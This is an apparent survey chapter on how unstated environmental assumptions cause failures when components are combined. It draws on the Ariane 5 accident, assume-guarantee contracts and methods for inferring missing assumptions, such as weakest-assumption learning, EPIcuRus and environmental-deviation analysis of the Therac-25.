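Official accident reports cover single cases, but they can show in detail who knew about an assumption. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket left its course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a device that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its design, and especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The failure went as follows:

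1. One part of the software aligns the device before lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that they could quickly resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had no use for this, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.
2. While running, this part calculates a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converts it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.
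3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. After about 37 seconds, the number was too large and the conversion failed.
4. The device's processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error. An identical back-up device had already shut down for the same reason, a fraction of a second earlier.
5. The device then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the air forces tore the rocket apart.

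The failed assumption was that the number would stay within its range while the alignment software was running. This was true of every trajectory Ariane 4 flew.

The developers knew about the general danger. They had analysed the code and found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that those three had either a physical limit or a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision.

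Other people had little chance of questioning the assumption. The source code contained no explanation for leaving the variables unprotected, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the amount of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the device's requirements and specification. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the three variables.

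This case meets the strictest test for an omitted assumption, because an engineer could have checked the condition before the rocket existed. The condition, "The horizontal velocity stays below this value for the first 40 seconds," describes the environment without mentioning any other component. The Board wants to require declarations of operating limits for critical equipment, and it thinks one for this device would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory.

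Testing would have revealed the problem too. The supplier could have put the device on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but the specification included no such flight. The engineers had also planned to use the real devices in simulations of the whole rocket, but in 1992 they replaced them with software models, partly because they considered the devices already fully qualified. After the accident, the Board reproduced the failure by simulating the actual trajectory. The European Space Agency's corrective measures, listed in *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*, include simulating real trajectories on the device's electronics.

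People had taken other things for granted besides the velocity. The rule that the processor should stop after any error made sense if errors came from random hardware faults, because a second device would then probably still be working, but not if both devices shared a design error. The main computer's programmers also relied on the device to send flight data, but it sent something else.

The rocket wouldn't have failed in this way if the engineers had switched off the alignment software at lift-off, even if nobody had written down the assumption about velocity. The Board's first recommendation is to switch the software off at that point. Its fifth is to identify all implicit assumptions in the code about the values that the equipment supplies. Both recommendations address a cause of the accident, but only the fifth depends on someone noticing an assumption.

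### Causes assigned in hindsight

An investigator works backwards from a failure and has to stop somewhere. In a study of spacecraft accidents, Nancy Leveson noticed that several reports implicated the software without investigating its development. She also looks for what she calls systemic factors, such as the flawed decision making and poor problem reporting behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An analyst who follows her approach might attribute the Ariane accident to the 1992 decision to leave the real devices out of the simulations, while one interested in assumptions will attribute it to the unprotected variable.

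An analyst could likewise count the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 under software, under false assumptions about users, or under both. Prokop (2024) includes them in a table of significant software failures, but notes that the table classifies each incident by how it first behaved, and that the root causes may not all lie in software. The aircraft's safety assessment had assumed a certain response from the pilots.

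The totals also depend on the categories each study uses. In Lutz's scheme, the Ariane accident could be an operating fault, because a check was missing, or a conditional fault, because a value passed a limit. In NASA's classification, it could count as absent code. It also resembles the failure to send an oversized message, which Fonseca and colleagues put under resource limits. The same failure could therefore fall into four different categories, none of them called "omitted assumption". For this reason, it would be a mistake to average the percentages from these studies or to assume that they differ because the kinds of system differ.

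Even if everyone used the same categories, a collection of failures couldn't show how dangerous omitted assumptions are. Suppose a company builds 100 systems from components, and 10 of them fail. An investigator finds an omitted assumption in 9 of the 10 and concludes that omissions are the main cause. But suppose an equally thorough examination of the 90 working systems found an omitted assumption in 81 of them. The failure rate would then be 10% both for systems with an omission (9 of 90) and for systems without one (1 of 10), which would not support the investigator's conclusion.

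These numbers are invented, but the high share among working systems is realistic, since nearly every specification leaves out something it depends on. The objection that the view can explain any failure rests on the same fact. To find out whether omissions raise the risk, researchers would have to choose a sample of combined systems before knowing how they turned out, record what each description leaves out, and then see which systems fail. None of the studies above did this. Ariane 4 flew repeatedly with the same unprotected variable, but counts of failures omit those flights.

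## How can assumptions be written so that a composition is checked against them?

The joint proof for the alarm and the fan used the alarm's premise about movement but did not show that the premise remained true with the fan present. Researchers in program verification avoid this omission by attaching the assumption to the component and requiring a separate proof that the rest of the system satisfies it.

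### A rule for two components

The basic statement is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, in which M is a component, A an assumption about its environment and G a property. As Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, define it, the triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies G. The simplest rule for two components has two premises and a conclusion:

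1. ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨G⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨G⟩

Here "true" is the assumption that every environment satisfies, and ∥ means the components run together. Suppose M1 is the alarm, M2 is the rest of the house, and A is the assumption that the sensor registers movement exactly when there is a burglar. Premise 1 holds. Premise 2 fails because the room can heat up and start the fan when no burglar is there. A model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach, would print this sequence of events as a counterexample, provided the model of the house includes the fan's effect on the sensor.

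The rule also reduces the work of checking. If M1 and M2 have 1,000 states each, the combined system can have a million. If an assumption with three states is enough, each premise involves at most about 3,000 states. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu point out that M2 itself could always serve as the assumption, but that would save no work. A useful assumption is much smaller than M2 but still strong enough for premise 1 to hold.

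### Contracts

The triple is about a particular component M, but a car maker has to tell a supplier what to build before that component exists. A contract therefore consists only of the pair (A, G). Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) collected the theory of these contracts in *Contracts for System Design*. They observe that designers commonly rely on hidden assumptions about parts of the system that other people are responsible for, and that nobody can check a hidden assumption against what those parts really do.

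In the mathematical version, a behaviour is a complete history of all the variables in the model, and the assumption A and guarantee G are sets of behaviours. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines an environment of the contract as anything whose behaviours all lie in A. An implementation is a component that meets G when it runs in every such environment.

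Under this definition, what G promises when A doesn't hold makes no difference, so two contracts can look different and still have the same environments and implementations. To avoid this, researchers replace G with "G, or not A", which is called saturation. For the alarm, the saturated guarantee is "if the sensor registers movement exactly when there is a burglar, the system calls the police exactly when there is a burglar". If a fan sets off the sensor and the alarm calls the police, the alarm has still met its guarantee, and whoever put the fan there has violated the assumption. Benveniste and colleagues regard assigning responsibility in this way as a main purpose of contracts.

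A contract is consistent if it has at least one implementation, and compatible if it has at least one environment. One contract refines another if it accepts every environment that the other accepts and, in saturated form, guarantees at least as much. A supplier can safely deliver a component built to a contract that refines the one requested. Incer and colleagues also state that composition preserves refinement. As long as the contracts are accurate, the system therefore still meets its own contract after such a replacement, although adding a new component can break it.

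For the composition of two contracts, Incer and colleagues credit Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport with the underlying principle. The composite is the smallest contract, in the order of refinement, that meets three conditions:

1. Any implementations of the two contracts, running together, implement the composite.
2. An implementation of the first, together with any environment of the composite, is an environment for the second.
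3. An implementation of the second, together with any environment of the composite, is an environment for the first.

For saturated contracts, these conditions lead to a formula:

- joint guarantee: G1 and G2;
- joint assumption: (A1 and A2), or not (G1 and G2).

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the same formula for any finite number of contracts.

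The second half of the joint assumption lets one component's guarantee satisfy another's assumption. Suppose the alarm assumes that the telephone line is free when it dials, and the owner installs a box that guarantees to clear the line whenever the alarm dials. If the box meets its guarantee, the alarm's assumption holds, and if it doesn't, "not (G1 and G2)" holds. Either way the joint assumption is true, so the composite requires nothing of its surroundings regarding the line. Without the second half, the owner would still have to ensure that the line is free, even though the box is there to clear it.

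### The fan's contract

The fan does the opposite of the box, because it makes the alarm's assumption harder to satisfy. With the letters used earlier (B for a burglar, M for movement at the sensor, P for a call to the police, H for a hot room and F for a running fan), the contracts are:

| | Assumption | Saturated guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A1: M ↔ B | G1: if M ↔ B, then P ↔ B |
| Fan | A2: true | G2: H → F, and F → M |

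According to the formula, the joint assumption is "M ↔ B, or not (G1 and G2)". It can be shortened. G1 is a conditional, so it is false only when M ↔ B is true and the police call is wrong, a case that the first half already covers. What remains is:

- M ↔ B, or not G2.

As long as the fan works as described, G2 is true, so the surroundings have to make M ↔ B true. In a hot room the fan runs and the sensor registers movement, so the composite requires its surroundings to have a burglar in every hot room.

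The contract states H → B as a condition that someone must meet, whereas joining the two specifications with "and" made it another assumed fact about the house. A designer who reads the contract will see that no owner can meet the condition.

A tool can detect the problem by checking refinement, which requires a third contract stating what the owner wants. If the owner wants correct police calls in both hot and cool weather, the owner's contract accepts a hot room without a burglar, but the composite excludes it, so the composite doesn't refine the owner's contract. Automatic checks for compatibility and consistency would miss the problem. The composite passes the compatibility check because it does have environments, such as a house that never gets hot and in which only burglars move.

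Calculating such a result for larger systems takes more than the formula. *Pacti* (2023), which describes a contract tool of the same name, says the standard definitions "do not lend themselves to implementations". One difficulty is that the raw result includes internal variables such as F, which the people living in the house don't need to know about. Removing F from the fan's guarantee leaves H → M, "a hot room registers movement". Comparing this shorter guarantee with the assumption "only burglars cause movement" makes the fault easier to see.

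A tool can't simply delete an internal variable from a contract, because other statements limit its values. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, explain that the tool may replace a demand on the surroundings with a stricter one, and a promise with a weaker one, but not the reverse. They extended Pacti to contracts that involve time, with conditions that hold at the start, always, or again and again. To their knowledge, earlier tools for such contracts could check a decomposition that a designer supplied but couldn't calculate a contract for the whole system that leaves out its internal variables.

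Their example is a car that brakes for obstacles. A supervisor chooses a speed from the measured distance, and the vehicle follows the command. The vehicle's contract assumes that the supervisor keeps returning to a mode in which the car may move. The supervisor guarantees this, so the car's surroundings don't have to. The supervisor in turn assumes that the traffic keeps returning to a state with neither an urgent hazard nor a warning. The case study they based the example on assumed only that urgent hazards would keep ending and that warnings would keep ending. That assumption was too weak, because the two could alternate forever and the car would never move.

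The same algebra can give the contract of a missing component. Suppose the whole car has to stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle over the next second. At a distance of 4 metres, its speed may be at most 3 metres per second. The vehicle's contract allows its speed to differ from the commanded speed by 0.5 metres per second, so any supervisor that commands 2.5 metres per second or less keeps the car within this limit. A supplier who received only the limit of 3 metres per second could build a supervisor that commands 3, and the car could then travel at up to 3.5.

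The tool can be stricter than necessary, so it can also reject combinations that would work. Narter and colleagues give a small example in which an exact calculation yields a demand that some environment can meet, but their procedure returns "false", which no environment can meet. The exact answer depends on what happened one step earlier, which the procedure doesn't take into account.

### Components that rely on each other

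The two-component rule covers an alarm that relies on the rest of the house. Often the two components rely on each other, since each is part of the other's environment. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, give this as the reason a rule for combining components is subtle. Their *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) illustrates the difficulty with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0.

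Each program guarantees that its own variable will always be 0 if the other variable always is. When the two run together, both variables do stay at 0, because each program only ever has a 0 to copy. Each program also guarantees that its own variable will eventually be 1 if the other eventually is. This is equally true of each program separately, but when the two run together, neither variable ever becomes 1.

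The two cases differ because "always 0" is a safety property and "eventually 1" is a liveness property. Any violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment. If either program broke its guarantee, one would have to do so first, while the other's guarantee still held, and its specification rules this out. A program can fail to satisfy a liveness property without ever taking a wrong step, so there is no first violation to rule out. In the same way, two programs that each guarantee to release a shared resource after the other has released one can end up waiting for each other.

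Even for safety properties, the argument depends on what "provided that" means. If a specification means only "if the assumption holds throughout, so does the guarantee", a component can break its guarantee first and still satisfy the specification, as long as the environment breaks the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. This allows a proof by induction. Both guarantees hold at the first step, and if they have held up to any given step, each specification ensures that its guarantee also holds at the next.

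The composition formula for contracts accepts the circular argument only under an assumption about the surroundings. Let X be "c is eventually 1" and Y be "d is eventually 1". The saturated guarantees are Y → X and X → Y, which both hold when X and Y are both true or both false. The joint assumption is "X and Y, or not (both guarantees)", which reduces to "X or Y". The composite therefore assumes that its surroundings will eventually make one of the variables 1, although they have access to neither. The formula also leaves an assumption of this kind for "always 0", where the two programs need no help. It is too cautious in that case because it uses the weaker reading of "provided that".

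*A Logical View of Composition* states that circular reasoning of this kind is unsound in general, but sound for safety properties under additional conditions. Yih-Kuen Tsay later added rules that allow liveness properties in assumptions. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) show that several published rules are sound but incomplete, meaning that for each rule, some true properties of a system cannot be proved by that rule alone. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) presents a circular rule that is both sound and complete. It also shows that proofs using its circular rules can be converted efficiently into non-circular ones and back, so the circular form may matter less than it seems.

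### Some environment or every environment

Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced interface automata in 2001. An interface automaton is a state machine that shows the order in which a component accepts inputs and produces outputs. If the machine has no arrow for an input in some state, its author assumes that this input won't arrive then. When two such machines run together, a combination of their states is illegal if one machine can send something that the other can't accept at that point. Interface automata are based on an optimistic definition of compatibility, under which two components are compatible if at least one environment can keep them out of the illegal states. The combined automaton records how an environment has to behave to do so.

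The calling card and the voice mail that clashed over "#" would pass an optimistic test of this kind, because they work together for a caller who never presses "#". They fail the stricter test in the reference model of 2000, which considers every environment that W allows.

The optimistic test is better suited to an unfinished design. If an engineer has chosen the alarm and the fan but not yet the program that controls them, the strict test would reject the pair, because an arbitrary controller might run the fan while the alarm is on. The optimistic test would accept the pair on condition that the controller avoids this, so the engineer would know what to rule out when writing the controller. Each component added later either meets some of the remaining conditions or leaves them for other components to meet.

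Once the engineer has added every component, the remaining conditions apply to people, weather and burglars, and the engineer has to compare them with W. Without this comparison, "compatible" means only that the system would work in an environment that meets those conditions.

### Assumptions checked at run time

Some assumptions can't be checked before the system runs, because no one knows what it will be connected to. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) propose proving the guarantee in advance and monitoring the assumption during operation. A component with the contract "if A, then G" gets a monitor that raises an alarm if A is false.

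They put the monitor in the component's own code, where it sees the inputs only after an input library, ready-made code for reading data, has processed them. The library can hide the very thing that the monitor should check. Their example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from a series of GPS readings. Each line of input holds a time, a latitude and a longitude. Times may not decrease, and latitudes lie between –90 and 90. One version of the program reads one number after another and ignores line breaks. Another reads a whole line and uses its first three numbers. Both are correct for the specified format, but they react differently when the format changes:

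| Change in the input | Version that reads single numbers | Version that reads whole lines |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds the altitude to each line | Misreads the numbers, and the monitor probably notices | Ignores the altitude and works correctly |
| The line breaks disappear | Works correctly | Uses only the first reading, gives a wrong distance and raises no alarm |

Suppose that the first line is "100, 52.1, 4.3, 12" and the next begins with "101". The first version reads 12 as the next time, which is earlier than 100, and 101 as a latitude, which is impossible, so the monitor detects the altitude. In the bottom right case, every number that the program uses is valid. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest adding the number of readings at the end of the data so that the monitor can detect when some are missing. A monitor inside the library could read the input directly, but they treat the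 library as a black box that they can't alter.

Before using a monitor, they also check that it never raises an alarm about input that satisfies the contract. They have no such test for deviations that the monitor misses. Comparing the two state machines would reveal these deviations, but deciding which of them do harm "seems harder". They describe a method and one small example, but no trial on deployed systems.

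This kind of monitor would not help with the burglar alarm, because the sensor sends the same signal for a fan as for a burglar. A monitor can check an assumption only if its inputs differ between when the assumption holds and when it fails. An engineer could let the monitor read the fan's switch, but would first have to know about the fan.

A system also needs a sensible response to what its monitor detects. The processor on Ariane 5 detected that a number was out of range and then shut down, as its specification required. Eunsuk Kang, David Garlan and colleagues have worked on a less drastic response to conflicts between components, in which the system temporarily weakens their requirements. Suppose the alarm has to inform the police within 60 seconds, and a medical device needs the same telephone line for 30 seconds just when the alarm has to dial. If the system relaxes the alarm's limit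 to 90 seconds, both calls can go through, whereas a fixed priority might have cancelled one.

This works best for requirements that come in degrees, such as times and distances. A requirement such as "Do not call the police to an empty house" can only be kept or broken. The people who wanted the requirements also have to specify how much weakening is acceptable. The software then has to predict whether the weaker versions can be met together, using a description of the environment that may itself be incomplete.

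### What nobody wrote

One objection to all these methods is that a contract protects only against what somebody wrote in it. This is partly true for the fan. If its contract omits F → M, the composite no longer implies that hot rooms contain burglars, so the refinement check can't report the hot, empty room as a conflict.

But the joint contract still includes the alarm's assumption, because it requires the sensor to register movement exactly when there is a burglar. The installer, who can see the fan, would read this requirement in the contract but would not find it in the specification S alone. A contract thus doesn't need to include every fact about the house, as long as it states everything each component needs and someone who knows the house reads it.

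Those needs may still be incomplete, because a maker who promises only that every burglar causes a call can prove this without the assumption about movement. But a blank assumption in a contract has a definite meaning, unlike an omission in an ordinary specification, which commits the writer to nothing. An alarm maker who promises P ↔ B and leaves the assumption blank claims that the alarm works in every environment, and a tester can try to refute that claim.

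Benveniste and colleagues expect a benefit even before anything is proved, because having to write assumptions down makes people think about them. They report that suppliers often have to redo work because nobody fully described the conditions of use, such as how other parts can fail or which shared resources can cause interference.

### What contracts cost

Lamport himself doubts that reasoning separately about components is usually worth the effort, and calls it "of little use" in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* (1998). He argues that an engineer designing a bridge divides the calculation into small steps but doesn't divide the bridge into smaller bridges. Ordinary mathematics already lets people split a proof wherever is convenient, which may not be at the boundary between two components.

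The argument is persuasive for a team that has a description of the whole system. It is weaker when the makers of a part don't know where it will be used. The makers of the alarm and the fan, for example, never had a joint description to split up. Abadi and Lamport had themselves written in *Conjoining Specifications* that a reusable component's specification must make explicit what it assumes of its environment. They also mention that dividing a proof had allowed automatic procedures to take over verifications that people previously had to guide by hand from start to finish.

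Contracts are hard to use without tools. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu say that having to write assumptions by hand has limited the practical impact of assume–guarantee reasoning, so they generate them automatically. Benveniste and colleagues worked through the requirements of a simple parking garage and found even this example "much too complex to be dealt with by hand".

Tools that calculate assumptions can also slow down sharply as the number of internal variables to remove grows. In one family of test problems with true-or-false variables, Narter and colleagues found that calculating the assumption took 0.06 seconds with 2 such variables, 27 seconds with 6, and more than 10 minutes with 8. Problems with real numbers and linear formulas took less than 0.8 seconds with up to 8 variables. These problems are artificial, so they show how quickly the calculation time can grow but not how long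 the calculation would take for a typical car or telephone switch.

Evidence from industry is limited. Benveniste and colleagues reproduce figures from VDC Research, a market research company, in which integration, testing and verification were late in 63% of cases in the car industry and 67% in medical technology. These older figures suggest that combining parts is a problem, but they don't show that missing assumptions caused the delays. In the car industry, project management caused delays more often than integration did. The industrial partners in SPEEDS, a European research project, judged that contracts had substantially improved the quality of their requirements. This is the partners' opinion, without a comparison group or a count of the failures that contracts prevented.

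## How can a missing assumption be found?

An installer can check the fan against the alarm's contract only if the alarm's maker thought to write down the condition about movement. Several research groups have built programs that propose such conditions. The programs differ mainly in what an engineer must supply, from a complete model of the component to a few sentences of English.

### A model and a property

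An engineer using the assume–guarantee triple has to invent the assumption. For a finite-state component and a safety property, a program can calculate the best one, which Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu call the weakest assumption. It must be safe, meaning that the component has the property in every environment that satisfies the assumption, and permissive, meaning that it excludes no environment in which the component has the property. A stricter assumption could also be safe, but an engineer who relied on it would reject some houses in which the alarm works.

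A small version of the alarm shows how the calculation works. It has three events:

- enter: a burglar comes in;
- move: the sensor registers movement;
- call: the alarm calls the police.

The machine calls after any movement, and the property forbids a call before the first entry. A program can derive the assumption in four steps:

1. It combines the states of the machine (waiting or about to call) with those of the property (nobody has entered yet, or somebody has). This gives four combinations, plus an error state for a call that comes before any entry.
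2. It marks the error state as bad.
3. It looks for combinations from which the machine can reach a bad state by itself. There is one, in which the machine is about to call and nobody has entered. The environment can't hold up the call, so the program marks this combination as bad too.
4. It forbids every event in the environment that leads to a bad combination. At the start, an entry is harmless, but a movement leads straight to the bad combination.

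The program derived the condition "no move before the first entry" without any information about fans, and an installer can check whether a fan meets it.

However, the calculated assumption is weaker than "only burglars cause movement". It allows any movement after a burglar has entered, because the property allows any call after that point. A fan that starts a month after a burglary could trigger a call to the police without violating the assumption. To exclude this, the engineer would have to add an event for the burglar's departure and forbid calls between a departure and the next entry. The calculation finds only the assumption needed to satisfy the stated property, so if the property is too weak, the assumption will be too.

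Often an engineer needs to know only whether one particular system works. For this purpose, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe a method that learns as much of the weakest assumption as that system requires. It uses L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an unknown set of event sequences. L* asks whether particular sequences belong to the set, guesses a state machine that describes it, and revises the guess when it receives a counterexample. A model checker supplies the answers. If the second component is a house in which only burglars move, the learning can go like this:

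1. L* asks about short sequences. "Enter" is acceptable, because the alarm stays silent. "Move" is not, because the alarm may then call with nobody in the house, and the same applies to any sequence that begins with "move".
2. The simplest guess that fits these answers is that nothing ever moves.
3. The model checker confirms that the guess is safe, since an alarm that never registers movement never calls.
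4. It then checks the house against the guess and finds a counterexample: a burglar enters and moves.
5. The method tests the sequence "enter, move" on the alarm. The property holds, so the guess was too strict.
6. L* changes the guess to "no move before the first entry". This is safe, and the house satisfies it, which completes the proof.

In a house with a fan, the last check produces the counterexample "move". The method tests this sequence on the alarm and the property fails, so the method reports a real fault instead of revising its guess. In a house where nothing ever moves, the method would have stopped at its first guess. The learned assumption never has more states than the weakest one and may have fewer. But the method needs a model of the house, so a manufacturer who doesn't know its customers' houses benefits more from the full calculation of the weakest assumption.

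### A specification that no machine can meet

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) describes how to derive assumptions from a specification alone, when the component doesn't exist yet. The method starts with a specification that no machine can meet in every environment and looks for an assumption under which some machine could meet it.

Their example is a simplified hardware design. A system receives requests and cancellations, and issues grants under two rules:

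- a grant follows every request at some later step;
- the step after a cancellation or a grant contains no grant.

If the environment cancels at every step, the system can never issue a grant and so can't obey the first rule. Several assumptions might help:

| Assumption about the environment | Result |
|---|---|
| It never cancels | Enough, but a system built this way could ignore cancellations altogether |
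| It stops cancelling again and again | Enough, but it restricts the environment even when there are no requests |
| At each request or later, it stops cancelling at least once | Not enough, because it can repeat its request while the system grants the first one, and cancel forever afterwards |
| After each request, it stops cancelling at some later step | Enough |
| After each request, it stops cancelling at some later step or receives a grant | Enough, and it demands less |

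Chatterjee and colleagues point out that infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the third row and the fourth. In some cases no single assumption is the weakest, so an engineer has to choose one.

Their algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the system and the environment take turns. It first removes as few of the environment's moves as possible, which produces rules of the form "the environment never does this". It then requires some of the remaining moves to be fair, meaning that if the environment has the chance to make such a move again and again, it must make it again and again. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all large cases. The algorithm instead finds a set from which no move can be dropped.

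The assumption must also restrict only the environment. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that a system built under an assumption guarantees nothing once the environment violates it. A system that could force a violation would therefore not have to guarantee anything. Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by accepting only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the system does. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calculates the weakest assumption of this kind and the weakest one that concerns only the inputs.

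A specification can be impossible because its requirements conflict, but this approach treats any impossible specification as missing an assumption. The mine pump's two goals conflict when high water and methane occur together, so the algorithm would add the assumption that they never do. The specification would then be achievable, but the mine would be just as dangerous. Similarly, for the alarm that had to report every movement but never call twice within ten minutes, the algorithm would add the assumption that movements are far enough apart. Both assumptions are false in practice. They are still useful to an engineer who reads them and recognises that the requirements conflict, but harmful if a tool adds them to the specification without anyone reading them.

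Involving the user earlier can produce more sensible proposals. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) describes a method that finds how the environment could defeat any system, then strengthens the assumptions step by step to rule out that behaviour. The candidate assumptions come from a library of templates, and users supply scenarios that help to select the good ones.

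### An executable model

State machines with a few named events describe an aircraft poorly, because its speed and altitude vary continuously. Engineers often model such systems in Simulink, a language for building models that can be run as simulations. *Mining Assumptions for Software Components using Machine Learning* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2020) presents EPIcuRus, a program that finds assumptions for Simulink models. It needs a model and a requirement that the model meets for some inputs and violates for others.

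The program EPIcuRus first runs many simulated tests and records which pass. It uses the results to learn a decision tree, a series of questions about the inputs that separates passing tests from failing ones. A path through the tree that ends in passing tests becomes a candidate assumption. Because tests cover only a sample of the inputs, a model checker then tries to prove that the requirement holds for every input that satisfies the candidate. If the proof fails, the program runs more tests, concentrating on inputs near the boundary between passing and failing.

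The running example is the autopilot of a De Havilland Beaver, a small aircraft. In calm air, the autopilot has to reach the chosen altitude within 500 seconds. The model sometimes fails to do this because the pilot controls the throttle, and the autopilot can't make the aircraft climb without enough power. In one decision tree, tests mostly passed if the throttle setting was between 0.44 and 0.57 and the pitch wheel was at 5 or more. The lower throttle limit matches the known assumption that the pilot provides enough power. The other limits may be unnecessary, in which case an engineer who adopted them would forbid safe flights.

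Gaaloul and colleagues tried the program on 18 requirements for four industrial models. It found a valid assumption for every requirement, and did so within an hour in about 78% of cases. Their way of choosing tests produced about 13% more valid assumptions than two kinds of random testing, in about 65% less time.

The decision tree can only compare one input at a time with a constant, but the real condition for a satellite may involve a sum of several inputs. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, therefore added genetic programming, which varies and recombines formulas over many rounds and keeps the more successful ones. Across 32 combinations of a requirement and an input pattern, the new version found a provable assumption for 31, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search. Its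 assumptions were also less restrictive.

One of the models was the attitude control component of ESAIL, a small satellite for maritime services. When the satellite points almost exactly where it should, this component must command almost no torque around one axis. It meets this requirement only if a ten-term expression of the satellite's rotation speeds and the momentum of its reaction wheels stays between –1 and 1. The researchers had worked out this condition with the satellite's engineers.

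When set to prefer less restrictive assumptions, the program produced formulas close to the engineers' own, but the model checker could not prove them. The program took about six hours to find an assumption that could be proved, and that one was simpler. Engineers must therefore choose between a proven condition that excludes some safe situations and a more accurate one that may allow a few dangerous ones. The comparison tests whether the program can rediscover a condition that experts already knew, so it is weaker evidence that the program can find one they had missed.

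*Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) presents a similar method and also warns that the learned assumption may fit the successful tests too narrowly and exclude other safe inputs. The user also has to specify the range of each input beforehand. The tests will not show what happens when a real input falls outside that range, as on Ariane 5, where nobody had run the inertial reference system with data from the new trajectory.

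### A model of the expected environment

The environment often has an official description, such as a manual that tells an operator which keys to press. An engineer can change this description slightly and see whether the system still works. In Kang's *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* (2021), a deviation Δ turns the expected environment E into another environment, E′. The system tolerates the deviation if its specification S and E′ still entail the requirement R. Any deviation that the system doesn't tolerate reveals an assumption.

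Engineers can look for deviations with HAZOP, a technique from safety engineering that applies a fixed set of guide words to each statement about a system. Kang's example is a network that delivers messages with an average delay of 50 milliseconds. With the guide word MORE, engineers ask what happens if the delay is longer, and with NOT, they ask what happens if messages never arrive. Engineers can also treat human errors as patterns. In a procedure with several actions, an operator may skip one or perform it twice.

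Programs can also calculate which deviations from the environment's expected behaviour a system tolerates. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, by Zhang, Garlan and Kang, proposes a formal definition of this tolerance, and Kang reports that their tool lists the tolerated deviations as sequences of events outside the expected behaviour. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, by Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), instead models the environment as a state machine and a deviation as a set of transitions added to it. Their tool calculates the largest sets of added transitions with which the system remains safe.

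Trying every set of additional arrows would take too long. A model with 5 states and 4 kinds of action can have up to 100 arrows (5 × 4 × 5). If 10 are already present, the other 90 can form more than 10^27 sets. The tool therefore starts with all possible arrows and computes which ones it must remove to prevent a violation. This can still take exponential time in the worst case. Users can exclude physically impossible deviations with a separate rule.

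Meira-Góes and colleagues applied the tool to a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients with overdoses in the 1980s. A nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and fires with "b". For X-rays, a turntable must first rotate a device called a flattener into the beam. An ordinary model checker finds no fault in either the Therac-25 or the earlier Therac-20 as long as the nurse follows the procedure.

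The tool showed that the Therac-20 tolerates a nurse's correction of a typing mistake and the Therac-25 does not. Suppose she types "e" by mistake, moves back with the "up" key and types "x". On the Therac-20, a hardware interlock blocks the beam until the flattener is in place. The Therac-25 has no interlock, so a nurse who continues quickly can fire an unflattened X-ray beam. The Therac-25 thus relied on an assumption that no nurse would correct the mode and fire before the turntable had finished moving. When the researchers changed the model of the terminal so that it ignores the keyboard until the turntable is in place, the tool rated both machines as equally robust.

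The researchers knew the cause of the accidents before they built the model, and the model already included the "up" key and the movement of the turntable. The result shows that the method can isolate such an assumption, but engineers in the 1980s would have benefited only if they had modelled the same details.

### A hierarchy of goals

Byron DeVries's Michigan State University dissertation, *Using Formal Analysis and Search-based Techniques to Address the Assurance* (2017), covers incomplete requirements and unwanted feature interactions. It starts from a goal model, which breaks each requirement down into smaller ones. A breakdown is incomplete if the smaller requirements can all hold while the larger one fails.

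He searches for both problems with the same two techniques. Symbolic analysis treats quantities such as sensor readings as unknowns in a logical formula and looks for values that produce a failure. An evolutionary search varies sets of values over many rounds and can reveal different ways the same requirement could fail. Each counterexample describes a situation, such as a particular combination of readings, that whoever wrote the requirements overlooked.

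The case study for incomplete requirements is an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The analysis found two requirements that had been broken down incompletely, one into parts that must all hold and the other into alternatives of which one is enough. DeVries revised both. In a braking system, the analysis found an interaction among three features, which an engineer who tested only pairs could have missed. DeVries also built versions of the analysis that look for incomplete requirements and feature interactions while the system is running.

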